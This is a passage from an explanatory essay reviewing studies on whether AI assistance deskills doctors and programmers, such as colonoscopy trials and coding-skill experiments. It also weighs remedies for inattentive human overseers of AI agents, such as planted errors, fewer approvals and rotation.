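The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen. Doctors then did some colonoscopies with the AI and some without it, depending on the date.

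The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before AI was introduced with 648 that doctors performed without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before AI was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards. This fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

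Other things changed besides the use of AI. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to examine more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have spent less time looking, but the researchers had no data on how long each examination took. The new patients may also have had fewer adenomas for reasons the adjustment didn't capture.

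The results with AI switched on strengthen these doubts. In trials, AI typically raises the share of patients with a detected adenoma by about eight percentage points. But doctors in the Polish centres found adenomas in 25.3% of patients when using AI, a lower share than they had found without it a few months earlier. A heavier workload or a different mix of patients could explain this, because either could lower detection whether the AI was on or off. Deskilling also remains possible, because doctors who had become less attentive might do worse with AI too.

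A later Norwegian study found no loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the share of patients in whom the doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
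|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more growths with AI, and neither group did significantly worse after losing it. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a growth after losing AI were 0.93 times the odds before they had it (95% interval 0.76 to 1.12). That interval excludes a loss as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69, but not a smaller one. The two studies also used different measures, since one counted adenomas and the other counted growths by size.

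Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing explains the difference. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. If both results are right, doctors may search less carefully while they are used to having AI, then recover once they stop using it. That would be a change of habit or effort more than a loss of skill. It would still matter for oversight, because people who oversee AI keep using it.

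Two other studies are weak evidence against lasting harm. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) found that detection without AI did not decline over three years at one centre, but the doctors' growing experience could have hidden a loss of skill. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that trainees who had learned with AI got better results in later colonoscopies, but it assessed only six doctors.

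Replying to letters about their study, Budzyń and colleagues now describe it as a source of hypotheses rather than firm conclusions. One letter, from van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) and also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, argues that doctors may redirect their attention to other parts of the work, such as judging which growths matter. This is possible, but the Polish study didn't measure those parts. For medicine as a whole, the evidence is thin. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study.

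### Do learners fail to gain it?

A person can also lack a skill because AI did the work that would have taught it to her. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this with 52 programmers, most of whom had at least seven years' experience. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library they hadn't used before. A randomly chosen half had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on debugging, reading code and the ideas behind the library.

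The group with AI averaged 50% and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic's summary of the study. If scores follow bell curves, a randomly chosen person from the AI group would score lower than one from the other group about 70% of the time. The gap was widest on debugging, the skill overseers need most. The AI group did not finish significantly faster.

How people used the assistant seemed to matter. Those who let it write the code and then asked questions until they understood it averaged 86%, while those who handed over the whole task averaged 39%. But only about 26 people had access to AI, and the researchers sorted them into six patterns of use, so each average comes from only a few people. Participants also chose how to use the assistant, and more curious people might have learned more anyway.

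This is good evidence that people who delegate a task learn less from it, but not that they lose what they already know, since nobody in the study knew the library beforehand. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so the gap might have shrunk or grown later.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) found that even a short session with AI can worsen people's unaided work (*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*). Across three experiments with 1,222 people, some participants had AI help and then lost it without warning. In the larger of two experiments on fractions, people who had used AI solved 71% of the final problems, compared with 77% for those who had worked alone. In the smaller one, the figures were 57% and 74%, but a flaw in how the researchers excluded weak participants probably exaggerated the gap. The researchers report a similar pattern for reading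 comprehension.

Adults don't forget how to add fractions in 15 minutes. The people who had worked alone had just practised on eleven similar problems, and those who had used AI may have been less willing to make an effort once it was gone. In the larger experiment, people who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about as many as people without AI. These two groups of AI users had scored about the same on a test beforehand, though they may have differed in other ways.

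Other experiments found gains. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews a supervised trial of 211 people by Contractor and Reyes, in which access to an assistant raised later unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain remained a week later, and it was concentrated among people who had asked for explanations. In a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about a thousand high-school students, an ordinary chatbot improved practice scores by 48% but lowered later exam scores by 17%. A version that gave hints instead of solutions raised practice scores by 127%, with no detectable harm to exam scores. Fan concludes that the evidence doesn't support a claim about whole populations in either direction.

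The brain activity study that Mitchell and colleagues cite adds little to this. Kosmyna and colleagues used scalp electrodes (EEG) and found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Liu and colleagues list the study among earlier ones with small samples. Even in a large sample, we would expect lower brain activity during a task if the AI was doing part of the work. That would not show that people had become less able to write or judge an essay alone.

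None of these experiments tested whether months of reviewing an agent's code make a programmer worse at reviewing code. Reviewing might instead improve the skill, because someone who reads code all day gets more practice at reading it than someone who mostly writes it. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, experience with AI agents made no detectable difference to how many silent defects people fixed. The greater risk is to newcomers who delegate a kind of work before they have learned to do it, because they may end up overseeing code they could not have written or repaired themselves.

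### Remedies

Mitchell and colleagues list more than twenty remedies, many of them borrowed from fields in which people watch machines or X-rays.

| Remedy | Tried on people who oversee AI? |
|---|---|
| Recording a judgement before seeing the AI's | Yes, for decisions with AI advice, but not for agents' requests |
| Fewer approvals | Yes, in Claude Code |
| Seeded errors | Yes, to measure attention; their use as training comes from airport screening |
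| Rotation and breaks | No known trial; borrowed from airports and laboratory studies |
| Regular work without AI | Only indirectly, in colonoscopy |

Recording a judgement first is a form of cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they can accept an AI's answer. Before opening the agent's change, the engineer might write that a late reply from the bank must never lead to a second refund. She could then check the code for this, and would have less reason to adopt the agent's view of what matters. Mitchell and colleagues draw on a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, in which designs of this kind reduced overreliance on AI but users tended to like them less. This is a practical obstacle, because people can switch to a product that doesn't slow them down. The technique also suits a few large decisions better than hundreds of small ones, since people are unlikely to write down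 an expectation before every shell command.

Reducing the number of approvals has better support. Auto mode caught far more dangerous commands than the testers did, and users' frequent rejection of plans suggests that they pay more attention to larger decisions. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend batching, in which the agent finishes a logical unit of work before presenting it for review. This helps people judge related actions together, but a batch can become too long to review well. In code review, for example, reviewers miss a larger share of the defects in large changes. A batch should therefore be only as large as it needs to be to make sense on its own.

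Planted errors can show whether an overseer is paying attention, as they did in Anthropic's experiment. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed error could trigger a break or retraining. But one person's score takes a long time to become reliable. If a developer receives one planted request each working day and catches ten out of 20 in a month, her true detection rate could be from about 30% to 70%. Planted errors also have to be harmless if she approves them, and a manager could misuse the scores to rank staff. Review time is easier to record but harder to interpret. Mitchell and colleagues treat faster reviews with steady approval rates as a warning sign, but the English breast-screening specialists sped up over a session without missing a larger share of cancers.

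Rotation and breaks are easy to introduce, and the drop in rejections after 50 requests is a reason to try them. They may not work, because the testers may have stopped looking out of habit rather than tiredness, and a developer who comes back from a ten-minute break would still expect the next request to be harmless.

Van de Sande and colleagues propose regular periods of work or simulation with the AI switched off. The Polish results cast some doubt on this idea, because doctors there performed 648 of their 1,382 later colonoscopies (47%) without AI. If their skill declined, it declined despite far more unaided work than any employer is likely to schedule. Deliberate practice might still preserve skill better than ordinary work, particularly if people learn afterwards what they missed.

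For newcomers, changing how the AI helps may be more effective than switching it off. In the trial by Bastani and colleagues, students who got hints instead of solutions still benefited during practice and showed no detectable loss in the exam. A company could set up its coding assistant to give hints during the first weeks on an unfamiliar system, though work would be slower while people learn.
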